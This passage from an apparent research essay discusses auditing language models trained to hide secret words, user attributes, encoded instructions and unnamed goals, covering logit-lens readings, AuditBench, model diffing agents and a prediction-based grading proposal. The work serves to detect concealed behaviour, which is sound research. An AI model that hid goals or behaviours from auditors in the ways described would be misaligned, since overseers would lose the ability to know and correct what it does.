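| User's gender | "Female" or "male" | No, only answers that suited one gender |
| Encoded instruction | For example, "reply in Polish" | Only in encoded form |

The secret-word models are evidence that internal readings can recover something the training text never stated. But a common noun that forms a single token is about the easiest target for a method that outputs tokens. If a model hid a concept with no name, the logit lens would still return a list of tokens, and the list would not show that none of them fitted.

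All of these studies planted goals that are easy to describe. In their first study, Cywiński and colleagues proposed moving on to abstract concepts and hidden objectives, but many of those would also have names. Success rates on AuditBench's hardest models were low even though each model's goal could be stated in one sentence. An unnamed goal would presumably be harder to identify, but nobody has measured how much harder.

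A written answer also records only what the researchers meant to plant. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* describes agents that compared a model trained to have a secret behaviour with the original model. The agents found differences but not the intended behaviour, and the researchers blame the model's training more than the agents. If a model learns something other than what its trainers intended, an auditor who correctly describes what it learned may be marked wrong.

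Auditors can also be graded without any written answer. A pipeline from Anthropic called CHIVE starts with behaviours that nobody planted. An investigator agent edits the prompt and measures how each edit changes the model's behaviour over 30 responses. Other agents then predict the results. Agents with tools for reading activations predicted no better than agents that only read the conversation. This is discouraging for the tools, although it concerns the causes of particular behaviours, not goals that persist across many settings. However, models trained on the results learned to predict how edits would change their own behaviour, including in settings absent from that training.

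Grading by prediction would suit a model that had learned an obscure scoring formula from scored examples alone. An auditor would describe what the model favors as well as it could, and a second agent would use that description to predict which of two new responses the model prefers. Someone guessing would get 60 or more out of 100 pairs right only about 3% of the time. The researchers would also need a model trained the same way on a quality with an ordinary name, such as politeness, and would have to check that both models had learned their scores equally well. If the descriptions predicted the politeness model's choices but not the other's, the failure would more plausibly be due to the lack of a name than to the training method.
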